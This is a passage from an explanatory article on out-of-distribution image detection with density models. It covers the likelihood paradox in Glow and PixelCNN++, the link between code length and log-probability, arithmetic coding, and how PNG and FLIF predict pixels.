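# Lossless image compressors such as PNG and FLIF as density models for out-of-distribution detection

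## Detecting unfamiliar images with a density model, and how it fails

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. One family of methods for images uses a density model, which assigns a probability to every possible image, and treats images with very low probability as likely OOD. However, density models often give simple, unfamiliar images a higher probability than their own training images. Since 2019, researchers have tried to correct this with lossless image compressors such as PNG and FLIF, which shrink an image file without changing any pixels.

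Detecting unfamiliar images matters in practice mostly because of classifiers, which pick one of their fixed labels for whatever picture they receive. When an input doesn't resemble the training data, a classifier can assign a nonsensical label with high confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) attributes this problem to the assumption that test data will resemble training data. Even small changes to an image can cause it. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which rotating a handwritten digit made a network predict a different digit with high confidence. Neighbouring fields study close variants of the problem. Anomaly detection, for instance, allows for a few abnormal samples in the training data. Unlike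 classifier-based detectors, a density model needs no labels.

### Bishop's proposal

The idea predates the models that made it practical for images. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed an industrial problem, which was that engineers could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. He identified novel input data as an important potential source of errors, proposed a quantitative measure of novelty, and tested it on oil flow monitoring.

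*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) describes the method in the form image researchers now use. The detector uses a density model p fitted to the training images. It accepts a new image x as in-distribution (from the same source as the training data) if log p(x) is above a chosen threshold ε, and otherwise flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD). Choosing ε requires only familiar images. If 95% of held-out familiar images score above ε, the detector will wrongly flag about 5% of familiar images. The rationale is that a classifier has few training samples in regions of low density, so its output there should not be trusted.

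All of this requires a good density model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) write in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that researchers long thought such a model was unattainable for data as complex as images or audio. Two neural networks that changed this appear throughout the later work.

### How PixelCNN++ and Glow assign a probability

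*PixelCNN++* (Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) models an image pixel by pixel, row by row. It computes the probability of the whole image as a product of conditional probabilities, p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … For each pixel, a convolutional network takes the pixels above and to the left and outputs a mixture of a few bell-shaped curves over brightness. The probability of the value 128 is the area under that mixture between 127.5 and 128.5, and the probabilities of 0 and 255 include the tails. Within a pixel, the model predicts red first, then green with a linear shift that depends on red, then blue with a shift that depends on both. The probabilities of the 256 possible values in each colour channel sum to 1, so the product is the probability of that exact 8-bit image.

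Glow, the network of Kingma and Dhariwal (2018), in *Glow*, takes another route. It turns the image x into an array of numbers z of the same size through a long chain of invertible steps, and it places a plain Gaussian distribution on z. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term accounts for how much the chain stretches or squeezes space around x. Computing a determinant for thousands of variables would normally be impractical, so the steps are designed to avoid this. In the main kind of step, the coupling layer, half of the channels pass through unchanged, and a small network uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The same network can recompute the scale and shift from the output, so the step can be undone exactly. The log-determinant of the step is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

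Glow computes a probability density, not a probability, and a density on integer pixel values can grow without limit. The standard remedy is to add random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to every pixel value. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows that the log-density averaged over this noise never exceeds the logarithm of the total probability that the model places on the unit cube that the noisy copies of the image fill. That total is a proper probability for the integer image, so Glow's log-density is, on average, a conservative estimate of the image's log-probability, which researchers can compare with the one from PixelCNN++.

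### Bits per dimension and AUROC

The negative log-likelihood of an image is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so more probable images have lower values. Dividing it by the number of pixel values gives bits per dimension. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to the four pixels of a greyscale image, the probability of the image is their product, 1/512. Its negative log-likelihood is 9 bits, or 9/4 = 2.25 bits per dimension.

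A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and a model that treats all 256 brightness levels as equally likely gives any such image exactly 8 bits per dimension. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, the 2016 paper that introduced the first PixelCNN, equates this unit with the bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each colour value, apart from a small overhead. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Glow reaches 3.35 bits per dimension and PixelCNN++ reaches 2.92. When Salimans and colleagues retrained PixelCNN++ with added noise in place of exact pixel probabilities, its figure rose to 3.11, which gives some idea of how much the noise adds.

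Researchers mostly evaluate detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If a higher score marks an image as more suspect, the AUROC is the chance that a random OOD image scores higher than a random in-distribution image. Suppose three in-distribution images score 3.1, 3.4 and 3.9, and two OOD images score 3.6 and 4.2. The OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so it measures only how well the scores rank images, and a user must choose a threshold some other way.

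### The image sets

Nearly all the experiments use pairs drawn from a handful of public image sets. Researchers train a model on one set and test whether its scores distinguish images from another. The counts below come from Serrà and colleagues, except in the last row.

| Set | Content | Original format | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | 32 × 32, colour | 60,000 |
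| CIFAR-100 | photographs in 100 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 60,000 |
| SVHN | house numbers from Google Street View | 32 × 32, colour | 99,289 |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 178 × 218, colour | 182,732 |
| FashionMNIST | items of clothing | 28 × 28, grey | 70,000 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28 × 28, grey | 70,000 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | photographs from the web | 32 × 32, colour | about 80 million |

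CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both small labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images. Serrà and colleagues warn that the two datasets also share some kinds of animals and vehicles, so CIFAR-100 is not strictly OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10. To compare all the datasets under one model, they shrink the larger images to 32 × 32 and repeat the grey channel of the smaller ones to make three channels.

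SVHN's test images seem to come from a simpler distribution than its training images, and density models accordingly give them a higher likelihood. *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) compared the 73,257 training images with the 26,032 test images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images lie in the features of a pretrained classifier. Two random samples of the training images were 3.3 apart, while a training sample and a test sample were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2. Since OOD experiments usually score the test images, this mismatch may explain some of SVHN's surprisingly high likelihood.

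### House numbers more probable than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues tested Bishop's proposal in 2018. They trained a Glow model small enough for a single GPU on CIFAR-10, then scored images that were not in the training set. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN test images averaged 2.389, so the model assigned higher probability to house numbers than to new photographs of the kind it was trained on. Over an image's 3,072 values, the gap is about 3,300 bits, which makes a typical SVHN image about 2^3300 times more probable under the model than a typical CIFAR-10 image. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST showed the same pattern, averaging 2.958 bits per dimension on held-out clothing images and 1.833 on MNIST digits.

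The histograms show the whole SVHN set shifted towards high likelihood, so a few outliers do not explain the averages. The same shift appears with two other types of density model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. Models trained on CelebA also assign higher likelihood to SVHN. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing, and the gap was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. The effect runs in only one direction, as a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. That Glow gives SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension, only a third of a bit better than the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, so house numbers are apparently easy for almost any image model to predict.

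Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around the average image, assumed that CIFAR-10 and SVHN share that average (roughly true), and restricted Glow so that it stretches space equally for all images. The average log-likelihood difference between the sets then reduces approximately to a sum over the three colour channels, where each term is a squared model weight times the amount by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's. That excess is positive in every channel, so SVHN gets the higher average likelihood whatever weights the training produces. They describe this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with a similar average but lower variance. Consistent with this explanation, fading images towards grey, which lowers their variance, raised their likelihood. But they admit that the expansion is crude, and the derivation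 does not cover the unrestricted Glow.

*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes the claim that one image set sits inside the other, because a simple classifier can easily separate them. I doubt that this settles much, since two sets that are easy to separate can still differ in variance in the way the algebra requires.

The paper's other, more important finding is that the reversal is worst in models built from convolutional networks and coupling layers. It is milder, though still present, in two flow models, MAF and BNAF, that use dense networks instead. Architectures that favour local pixel patterns may therefore be part of the cause.

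Other groups have reproduced the reversal. Zhang and colleagues measured 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.13 on SVHN with a PixelCNN. Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used the negative log-likelihood as the score for detecting SVHN images. Both models had an AUROC of 0.083.

An AUROC of 0.083 is far below the 0.5 of random guessing. Glow gives the SVHN house number a lower likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph in only about one pair in twelve, so it separates the two sets very well but ranks them in the wrong order. Flagging the most probable images instead would raise the AUROC for SVHN to 0.917, but it would lower CelebA from 0.621 to 0.379 and miss every image of pure random noise, which the original rule detects perfectly (1.000). Serrà and colleagues also tried flagging images whose likelihood lies far from the training average in either direction.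 With Glow, this gives 0.845 for SVHN but 0.458 for CelebA, slightly worse than guessing, because many faces have about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs.

Newer generative models have the same problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tests a diffusion transformer, an image generator that learns to remove noise, trained on the large ImageNet collection. Its training loss, used as a stand-in for the likelihood, did badly at flagging photographs of textures and decently on photographs of plants and animals. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, still call likelihoods "notoriously unreliable" for this purpose, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) proposes another repair for flow models like Glow. According to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution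 Detection* (2026), generative models as a group still perform worse than detectors trained specifically to discriminate.

Glow and PixelCNN++ assign misleadingly high probabilities to images of house numbers, digits on a black background and single-colour squares. These are all simple pictures, which compress to small files. Serrà and colleagues therefore suspected that a lossless compressor, which has no training set, might measure the part of the probability that misleads the detector, so that it could be subtracted.

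## Why a code length is a negative log-probability

A file size can be subtracted from a log-probability because the two are the same kind of quantity. A lossless compressor turns every possible image into its own string of bits, called a codeword, and the number of bits is the image's code length. Only two codewords can be one bit long and only 1,024 can be ten bits long, so a compressor that shortens the codewords of some images must lengthen those of others. A density model has the same constraint because its probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of some images lowers that of others.

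### The Kraft inequality

Suppose a code gives four images, A to D, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the bits 110010 split in only one way, into 110, 0 and 10, which stand for C, A and B. A code is uniquely decodable if every string of bits corresponds to at most one sequence of images. The Kraft inequality states that the code lengths L(x) of any uniquely decodable code satisfy

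Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all images x. For A to D it is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

The proof is easiest for codes like this one, where no codeword is the beginning of another. Each codeword can be read as the first binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The numbers that start with 110 run from 0.75 to 0.875, an interval of width 1/8, and a codeword of L bits takes up an interval of width 2^(−L). The intervals cannot overlap, so their widths add up to at most 1. Leon Kraft published this case in 1949, and Brockway McMillan extended it in 1956 to all uniquely decodable codes. A counting argument proves the extension. If K is the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords, then K^n is the sum of 2^(−total length) over all sequences of n codewords. In a uniquely decodable code, at most 2^t of these sequences have a total length of t bits, so each possible total length contributes at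 most 1 to K^n. If the longest codeword has m bits, there are at most nm possible total lengths, and therefore K^n ≤ nm. This holds for every n, so K cannot be greater than 1, because K^n would then grow exponentially with n and eventually exceed nm.

If we define q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), the values of q are positive and sum to at most 1, so they form a probability distribution, possibly with some probability left over. Taking logarithms gives L(x) = −log₂ q(x), so the code length is the negative log-likelihood of the image under q. Serrà and colleagues use this identity to treat a compressor as a probabilistic model. They report the length in bits per dimension. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions, so a length of b bits per dimension gives it a probability of 2^(−3,072b). According to Zhang and colleagues, FLIF needs 4.19 bits per dimension for an average CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 12,900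 bits in total, which corresponds to a probability of about 2^(−12,900).

Any model p can also be turned into a code. Each image x gets a length of −log₂ p(x) bits, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up can only make the Kraft sum smaller, so the lengths still satisfy the inequality. Ho, Lohn and Abbeel (2019) point out in *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding* that a code with these lengths therefore always exists.

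If images come from a distribution P, the average of −log₂ P(x) is the entropy of P. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki prove that no code of this kind has an average length below the entropy, and that rounding up −log₂ P(x) adds less than one bit. For example, if A to D are all equally common, the entropy is 2 bits, but the code above averages (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. The extra quarter of a bit arises because q gives A a higher probability than the others when A is no more common. So a compressor produces short files for a collection of images to the extent that its q is a good density model of that collection.

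### Arithmetic coding

The Kraft inequality guarantees that a code exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute one. Ho and colleagues note that Huffman coding, the classic construction, would need the probability of every possible image. There are 256^3072 possible 32 × 32 colour images. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by processing one symbol at a time.

An example row has three pixels, each of which is black with probability 0.6, grey with probability 0.3 or white with probability 0.1. The row to encode is grey, black, white.

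1. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities. Black gets 0 to 0.6, grey gets 0.6 to 0.9, and white gets 0.9 to 1.
2. The first pixel is grey, so the coder keeps 0.6 to 0.9 and divides it in the same proportions. Black now gets 0.6 to 0.78.
3. The second pixel is black, so the coder keeps 0.6 to 0.78 and divides again. White gets the top tenth, from 0.762 to 0.78.
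4. The third pixel is white, so the coder keeps 0.762 to 0.78. The width of this interval is 0.018, which is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1, the probability of the row.
5. The coder sends the shortest string of bits for which every number starting with those binary digits lies inside the final interval. Here it is 1100010, which covers 0.7656 to 0.7734.

The decoder has the same probabilities and repeats the divisions. The number it received lies between 0.6 and 0.9, so the first pixel is grey. Within that interval, the number lies in the part for black, so the second pixel is black, and so on.

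The row has a negative log-likelihood of −log₂ 0.018 = 5.80 bits, and the message takes 7 bits. The excess is always less than two bits. If the final interval has width p, let k be −log₂ p rounded up to a whole number, plus 1. Then 2^(−k) is at most p/2, so if the line from 0 to 1 is divided into steps of size 2^(−k), the final interval is at least two steps wide. The first step that begins inside the interval begins less than one step from the interval's left end, so the whole step fits. That step corresponds to a codeword of k bits, and k is less than −log₂ p + 2.

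The coder adds this excess only once per message, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. Over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, two bits come to less than 0.001 bits per dimension. A code with a separate codeword for every symbol must use at least one bit for each, even if the symbol is almost certain, whereas an arithmetic coder uses only about 0.01 bits for a symbol with probability 0.99.

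The sender and receiver must compute exactly the same probabilities, or their intervals will differ and the message may become unreadable. Zhang and colleagues had to deal with this when they built a compressor from a PixelCNN-style network. The original PixelCNN++ code approximates its probabilities to keep the calculation numerically stable, so they changed the formula to one they could evaluate exactly. They also mixed in a uniform distribution over the 256 brightness values with a weight of 0.0001. This gives every value a probability of at least 0.0001/256, so no pixel value needs more than about 21.3 bits. In a follow-up, *Parallel Neural Local Lossless Compression*, Zhang, Townsend and colleagues found that even the same network on the same processor could produce slightly different numbers when the encoder and decoder processed pixels in batches of different sizes.

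### From pixels to images

Arithmetic coding works just as well if the probabilities change at every symbol, as long as the decoder can work out the new ones from what it has already decoded. The width of the final interval is then the product of the conditional probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum. For an image,

L(x) ≈ Σ −log₂ q(xᵢ | context of xᵢ)

where the context is whatever part of the already coded pixels the coder uses to predict pixel i. This is the same chain rule that PixelCNN++ uses, but with bits in place of probabilities.

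The context determines what kind of density model a compressor is. If the context is only a few nearby pixels, the compressor is a local model. Zhang and colleagues define such a model with a horizon h, where each pixel depends on the h pixels to its left in the same row and on the pixels up to h rows above and up to h columns to either side. That is four pixels for h = 1 and 24 for h = 3. A full model of a 32 × 32 image can use up to 1,023 earlier pixels.

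Given their contexts, two pixels in different parts of the image are independent under a local model. The parallel version of Zhang and colleagues' compressor uses this to decode such pixels simultaneously. With h = 3, the formula in the follow-up paper gives 156 steps for a 32 × 32 image, compared with 1,024 for a model in which each pixel depends on all earlier ones. The independence also means that a local model can penalise only implausible transitions between neighbouring pixels, so it can't penalise an image for having, say, a wheel where an eye should be.

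### An example with eight pixels

As a made-up example, a coder compresses a row of eight greyscale pixels. It uses 8 bits for the first pixel. It predicts that each later pixel equals its left neighbour and codes only the residual, the actual value minus the predicted one. Residuals wrap around at 256, so there are 256 possible values. Residual 0 has probability 1/2, +1 and −1 have probability 1/8 each, and the other 253 values share the remaining 1/4 equally. The code lengths are therefore 1 bit for a residual of 0, 3 bits for +1 or −1, and log₂(4 × 253) ≈ 9.98 bits for anything else.

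The row 100, 101, 101, 102, 102, 102, 103, 103 has residuals +1, 0, +1, 0, 0, +1, 0. The first value takes 8 bits, each 0 takes 1 bit and each +1 takes 3 bits, so the row takes 8 + 4 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 21 bits, compared with 64 bits uncompressed. Other rows compress better or much worse.

| Row | Residuals after the first pixel | Code length in bits | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| eight equal pixels | seven 0s | 15 | 1.9 |
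| 100, 101, 101, 102, 102, 102, 103, 103 | four 0s, three +1s | 21 | 2.6 |
| 100, 102, 101, 103, 101, 103, 102, 102 | one 0, two −1s, four of ±2 | 55 | 6.9 |
| any row that changes by more than 1 at every step | seven of the other 253 values | 78 | 9.7 |
| any row, stored raw | | 64 | 8.0 |

The constant row is 2^6 = 64 times more probable than the gently rising one, and about 2^63 times more probable than a row with seven large jumps. The third row contains the same eight brightness values as the second in a different order, but its code is 34 bits longer. Adding 50 to every pixel of the second row or reversing the direction of its slope does not change its code length.

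There are 2^64 possible rows, and the Kraft inequality allows at most 2^21 of them to have codewords of 21 bits or fewer. If some rows get codewords shorter than 64 bits, others must get codewords longer than 64 bits, and under this coder those are the rows with many large jumps. A row of random values takes about 77 bits on average, so this coder makes random noise much less probable than a coder that treats all rows equally does.

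The 21-bit row could be part of a cloudless sky, a painted wall, a cheek or the background of a house number, and the coder would assign it the same probability. A smooth image gets a high probability whatever it depicts. A photograph of foliage gets a low probability even if a user has a million photographs of foliage, because the coder has no training data and its bias toward small residuals is fixed in advance.

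### Unused codewords and file headers

The identity L(x) = −log₂ q(x) is exact, but q may sum to less than 1. Removing image D from the four-image code above leaves the codeword 111 unused and lowers the sum to 7/8. Dividing every q(x) by 7/8 would restore a proper distribution and shorten every length by 0.19 bits. Because this correction is the same for every image, it does not change how a detector ranks them.

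A file header has a similar effect. If every file starts with the same b-bit header, every q shrinks by a factor of 2^b. This matters more for small images. A 100-byte header adds 0.26 bits per dimension to a 32 × 32 colour image, but only about 0.001 to a 500 × 374 one.

Zhang and colleagues found that PNG needs 6.58 bits per dimension for ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32, 5.71 at 64 × 64 and 5.12 at roughly their original size. Their neural compressor, trained on CIFAR-10, has no PNG header but also improves, from 4.02 to 3.69 to 3.24. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the images, since neighbouring pixels differ less in a large photograph than in a shrunken one. But PNG improves by 1.46 bits and the neural compressor by only 0.78, which suggests that fixed overhead noticeably increases PNG's file sizes for small images. Headers don't affect comparisons between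 images of the same size, but they do affect any rule that compares the compressor's bits per dimension directly with a trained model's.

Another kind of slack is less convenient because it can vary from image to image. PNG lets the encoder choose among several predictors for each row, so many files decode to the same image. The encoder writes only one of them, and the others are also unused codewords. The total probability that the format could assign to the image is the sum of 2^(−length) over all these files, so 2^(−length) for the one file written understates it.

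### Comparing a code length with a density from Glow

A model such as PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to 8-bit images, so its negative log-likelihood is directly comparable with a code length. Glow outputs a probability density, which must be multiplied by the volume of a small region to give a probability, so the density's logarithm corresponds to a code length only once the size of the region is fixed. Whole-number pixel values are 1 apart, so the natural region is a unit cube with volume 1, and no correction is needed. Rescaling the pixel values to run from 0 to 1 multiplies the density by 256 per dimension. Glow's 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 would then become −4.65, and adding back the 8 bits makes it comparable again.

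The second difficulty is that a density can be arbitrarily high at isolated points. For example, a model could place a very narrow bell curve on each of the 256 whole brightness values, all with equal weight. If the standard deviation is 0.001, the density at each whole value is about 1.56, and its negative logarithm is −0.64 bits. If the standard deviation is one millionth, the negative logarithm is −10.6 bits. However, all 256 values are still equally likely under the model, so any code based on it needs 8 bits per value. This is why Glow's evaluation adds noise to the pixel values, which is called dequantization.

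The benchmark figure averaged over this noise is at least the length of a code built for the total probability of the unit cube, a bound from Theis and colleagues. The bound holds because the logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average.

Suppose a model's density for one pixel value is 0.02 over the lower half of the unit interval and 0.06 over the upper half. The total probability is 0.04, which corresponds to 4.64 bits. The average over the noise is (5.64 + 4.06)/2 = 4.85 bits, which is 0.21 bits too high. *Flow++* (2019) explains that a model can't improve its benchmark score by collapsing onto the integers, because the score can never be better than that of the corresponding discrete model.

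*Flow++* shrinks the gap by replacing the uniform noise with noise from a second network and correcting for that noise's density. In the example above, noise that falls in the upper half three times as often as in the lower half has densities 1.5 and 0.5. Then 0.06/1.5 and 0.02/0.5 both equal 0.04, and the gap vanishes. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), comparisons without this step put continuous models at a disadvantage. Diffusion models have an extra mismatch because they train on images with Gaussian noise but are evaluated with uniform noise. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that this worsens their likelihoods.

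Ho and colleagues compressed images into real files whose lengths closely matched the theoretical code lengths. Their method for flow models adds random noise to the pixels before coding them, which would normally waste bits. To avoid this, it takes the noise from spare random bits. The decoder can reconstruct the noise and recover those bits, so they add nothing to the net code length. Zhang and colleagues' comparison lists this method at 3.12 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, against 5.87 for PNG and 4.19 for FLIF.

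Subtracting a compressor's code length from Glow's negative log-likelihood is therefore valid as long as both refer to 8-bit images. The dequantization gap makes the result slightly too high, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that the gap is the same size for every image.

### Kolmogorov complexity and "universal" compressors

Serrà and colleagues also describe the code length as an estimate of an image's complexity. This idea is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the image and then stops. No algorithm can compute it for every input. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order, print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and stop. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

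A lossless compressor gives an upper bound on an image's Kolmogorov complexity, because the decompressor and the compressed file together form a program that prints the image. The bound is the code length plus the length of the decompressor. The decompressor's length is the same for every image, but it can be far larger than the images in these experiments. A 32 × 32 colour image takes up 3,072 bytes uncompressed. Zhang and colleagues' neural compressor, which they describe as small, has 2.75 MB of weights, about 900 times as much. For a single small image, a program that contains the raw pixels gives a tighter bound.

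The constant cancels when we compare two images using the same compressor, but the difference between two upper bounds can be far from the difference between the true complexities. An image filled with noise by a short random-number generator with a fixed seed has a low Kolmogorov complexity, but PNG and FLIF would find no pattern in it and would need about 8 bits per dimension or more. Shuffling the pixels of all images in the same fixed way barely changes their Kolmogorov complexity, since one short program can undo the shuffle, but it can make neighbour prediction compress them much worse. In the eight-pixel example, a reordering raised the code length from 21 bits to 55.

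Serrà and colleagues call the compressor a "universal model", meaning that it suits all possible inputs and favours no kind of content. In information theory, universality is a much stronger property. No practical compressor is universal in the Kolmogorov sense, which requires its code lengths to be at most a constant longer than those of any other computable code. The constant is the length of a program that implements the other code.

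PNG and FLIF compress measurably worse than a universal coder would. On SVHN's house numbers, the neural compressor that Zhang and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 needs 2.13 bits per dimension, while FLIF needs 2.93 and PNG needs 5.68. The gap to FLIF is about 2,460 bits per image, which adds up to 8 MB over the 26,032 SVHN test images. The gap to PNG adds up to about 35 MB. A universal coder run over the whole set would exceed the neural compressor's total by no more than about the size of the network and its code, and the network's weights are about a third of the size of the FLIF gap. The neural compressor also beats both formats on faces and on ImageNet photographs, although it was trained on neither.

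Serrà and colleagues' weaker claim is easier to defend. A compressor that predicts pixels from their neighbours has no information about what an image depicts, so it can favour animals over house numbers only through their textures and edges. But it has strong built-in assumptions about how neighbouring pixels relate, and these differ between formats. On CIFAR-10, FLIF's code is 1.68 bits per dimension shorter than PNG's, so FLIF makes a typical image from that dataset about 2^5,200 times more probable than PNG does. The difference comes from how each format predicts a pixel and how it codes the residual.

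## How PNG and FLIF predict and code each pixel

PNG and FLIF predict each pixel and code the residual, much like the eight-pixel coder. PNG compresses the residuals with a general-purpose compressor that is also used for text. FLIF uses a coder designed for residuals, which adapts its probabilities to each image.

### PNG's five row filters

A PNG encoder stores a colour image row by row, usually with three bytes per pixel for red, green and blue. It filters each row with one of five filters before compressing it. Adler, Boutell and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, define the filters using three neighbours of the current byte x. These neighbours belong to the same colour channel as x, with a in the pixel to the left, b in the pixel above, and c in the pixel above and to the left. The table applies each filter to an example with a = 100,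 b = 120, c = 102 and x = 121.

| Filter | Predicted value | Prediction in the example | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 121 |
| Sub | a | 100 | 21 |
| Up | b | 120 | 1 |
| Average | (a + b)/2, rounded down | 110 | 11 |
| Paeth | whichever of a, b and c is nearest to a + b − c | 120 | 1 |

In the example, the two pixels on the left are nearly equal (100 and 102), and the pixel above x is much brighter. This pattern suggests a vertical edge, so the pixel above is the best guide to x. The Paeth filter picks it in three steps:

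1. It computes p = a + b − c = 100 + 120 − 102 = 118, which is the value x would have if brightness changed at a constant rate in each direction.
2. It measures how far p is from each neighbour. The distance is 18 to a, 2 to b and 16 to c.
3. It predicts the nearest neighbour, b = 120. If two neighbours are equally near, a takes precedence over b, and b over c.

As in the eight-pixel coder, residuals wrap around at 256, so each one fits in a byte. Neighbours outside the image count as 0. The encoder also starts each row with one byte recording the filter it used, so a 32 × 32 colour image becomes 32 rows of 97 bytes, or 3,104 bytes.

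PNG's filters predict each colour channel only from its own values, even though red, green and blue values usually rise and fall together.

The PNG specification leaves the choice of filter to the encoder. A common rule is to try all five filters on each row and keep the one whose residuals have the smallest sum of absolute values, which is faster than compressing the row five times. With five choices per row, an encoder can filter a 32-row image in about 2 × 10^22 ways, so PNG's code length depends on the encoder as well as the format.

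### DEFLATE

PNG then compresses the filtered bytes with DEFLATE, a two-stage method designed by Phil Katz and described in *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996).

The first stage is LZ77 matching. The compressor checks whether the next three or more bytes occurred within the previous 32,768 bytes. If they did, it can replace them with a pair of numbers, the length of the repeat (3 to 258 bytes) and the distance back to it. If not, it writes the next byte unchanged, as a literal. A repeat may run past the current position, so after the bytes X and Y, a pair with length 5 and distance 2 produces X, Y, X, Y, X. A single zero followed by a pair with length 258 and distance 1 produces 259 zeros.

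The second stage is Huffman coding, which gives each symbol a codeword with a whole number of bits. Literals and match lengths share one set of 286 symbols, and distances have a separate set. The Huffman algorithm repeatedly merges the two rarest symbols into one, and each merge adds a bit to the codewords of the symbols involved, so rare symbols get the longest codewords. Huffman coding is ideal if all the probabilities are powers of 1/2, as they are for the residuals 0, +1 and −1 in the eight-pixel example. But even an almost certain residual still takes a whole bit.

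The encoder can use a code table that is part of the format, or it can fit a table to the image and include it in the file. The built-in table uses 8 bits for byte values 0 to 143 and 9 bits for 144 to 255, so it does not compress literals. A fitted table takes up space, but the encoder only has to send the length of each codeword, because DEFLATE's numbering rules determine the codewords from their lengths. For example, if the symbols A, B, C and D have codewords of 2, 1, 3 and 3 bits, the codewords must be 10, 0, 110 and 111.

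Matching codes long runs in very few bits. With the built-in table, a run of 258 zeros takes 13 bits, or about 0.05 bits per value. Matching helps much less in a photograph. Copying three bytes from the row above takes 17 bits with the same table: 7 for the length, 5 for the distance code and 5 more to specify the exact distance. If a fitted table codes a typical residual in 5 bits, writing three literals takes only 15. PNG therefore compresses most photographs mainly through its filters and its Huffman code.

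### The fixed bytes in a small PNG file

Every PNG file contains some bytes that don't encode pixels. The file starts with an 8-byte signature, followed by blocks called chunks, each of which uses 12 bytes for a length, a name and a checksum. A minimal file has three chunks. The first also holds 13 bytes of basic information such as the width and height, the second holds the compressed pixels with 6 bytes of wrapping around them, and the last holds no data. These extra bytes total 8 + 25 + 18 + 12 = 63 bytes, or 504 bits.

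This adds 0.16 bits per dimension for a 32 × 32 colour image and 0.64 for a 28 × 28 greyscale image such as an MNIST digit, which has only 784 values.

A fitted Huffman table adds more bits. If the residuals take all 256 values, the encoder has to send about 258 codeword lengths. At 2 bits each, plus the table's own header, that is roughly 0.19 bits per dimension for a 32 × 32 colour image. The table's size varies between images because DEFLATE can use a single code for a run of up to 138 unused symbols.

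The fixed bytes can make up most of the file if the image is very simple. For example, a 32 × 32 image of a single colour can use the Sub filter on every row, which makes all 32 filtered rows identical. Coding the pixels with the built-in table then takes about 290 bits, or 37 bytes. Of the file's 100 bytes, 63 are the same for every image of that size.

### FLIF's colour transform and prediction

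Jon Sneyers and Pieter Wuille presented FLIF, the Free Lossless Image Format, at an IEEE image-processing conference in September 2016, according to FLIF's *Publications* page. FLIF's specification covers version 0.2 of the encoder, released the same month.

FLIF usually starts by converting red, green and blue (R, G and B) into a brightness value Y and two colour differences, Co and Cg:

Y = ⌊(⌊(R + B)/2⌋ + G)/2⌋

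Co = R − B

Cg = G − ⌊(R + B)/2⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The decoder can undo the transform exactly despite the rounding. A grey pixel has Co = Cg = 0, so a grey image takes almost no bits beyond those for its brightness channel.

The transform also helps with colour images. Suppose one pixel has the values (117, 107, 97) and its right neighbour has (120, 110, 100), which is slightly brighter but has the same tint. PNG's Sub filter leaves a residual of 3 in each channel. In FLIF's channels, the first pixel becomes Y = 107, Co = 20, Cg = 0 and the second becomes Y = 110, Co = 20, Cg = 0, so only the brightness channel, Y, changes.

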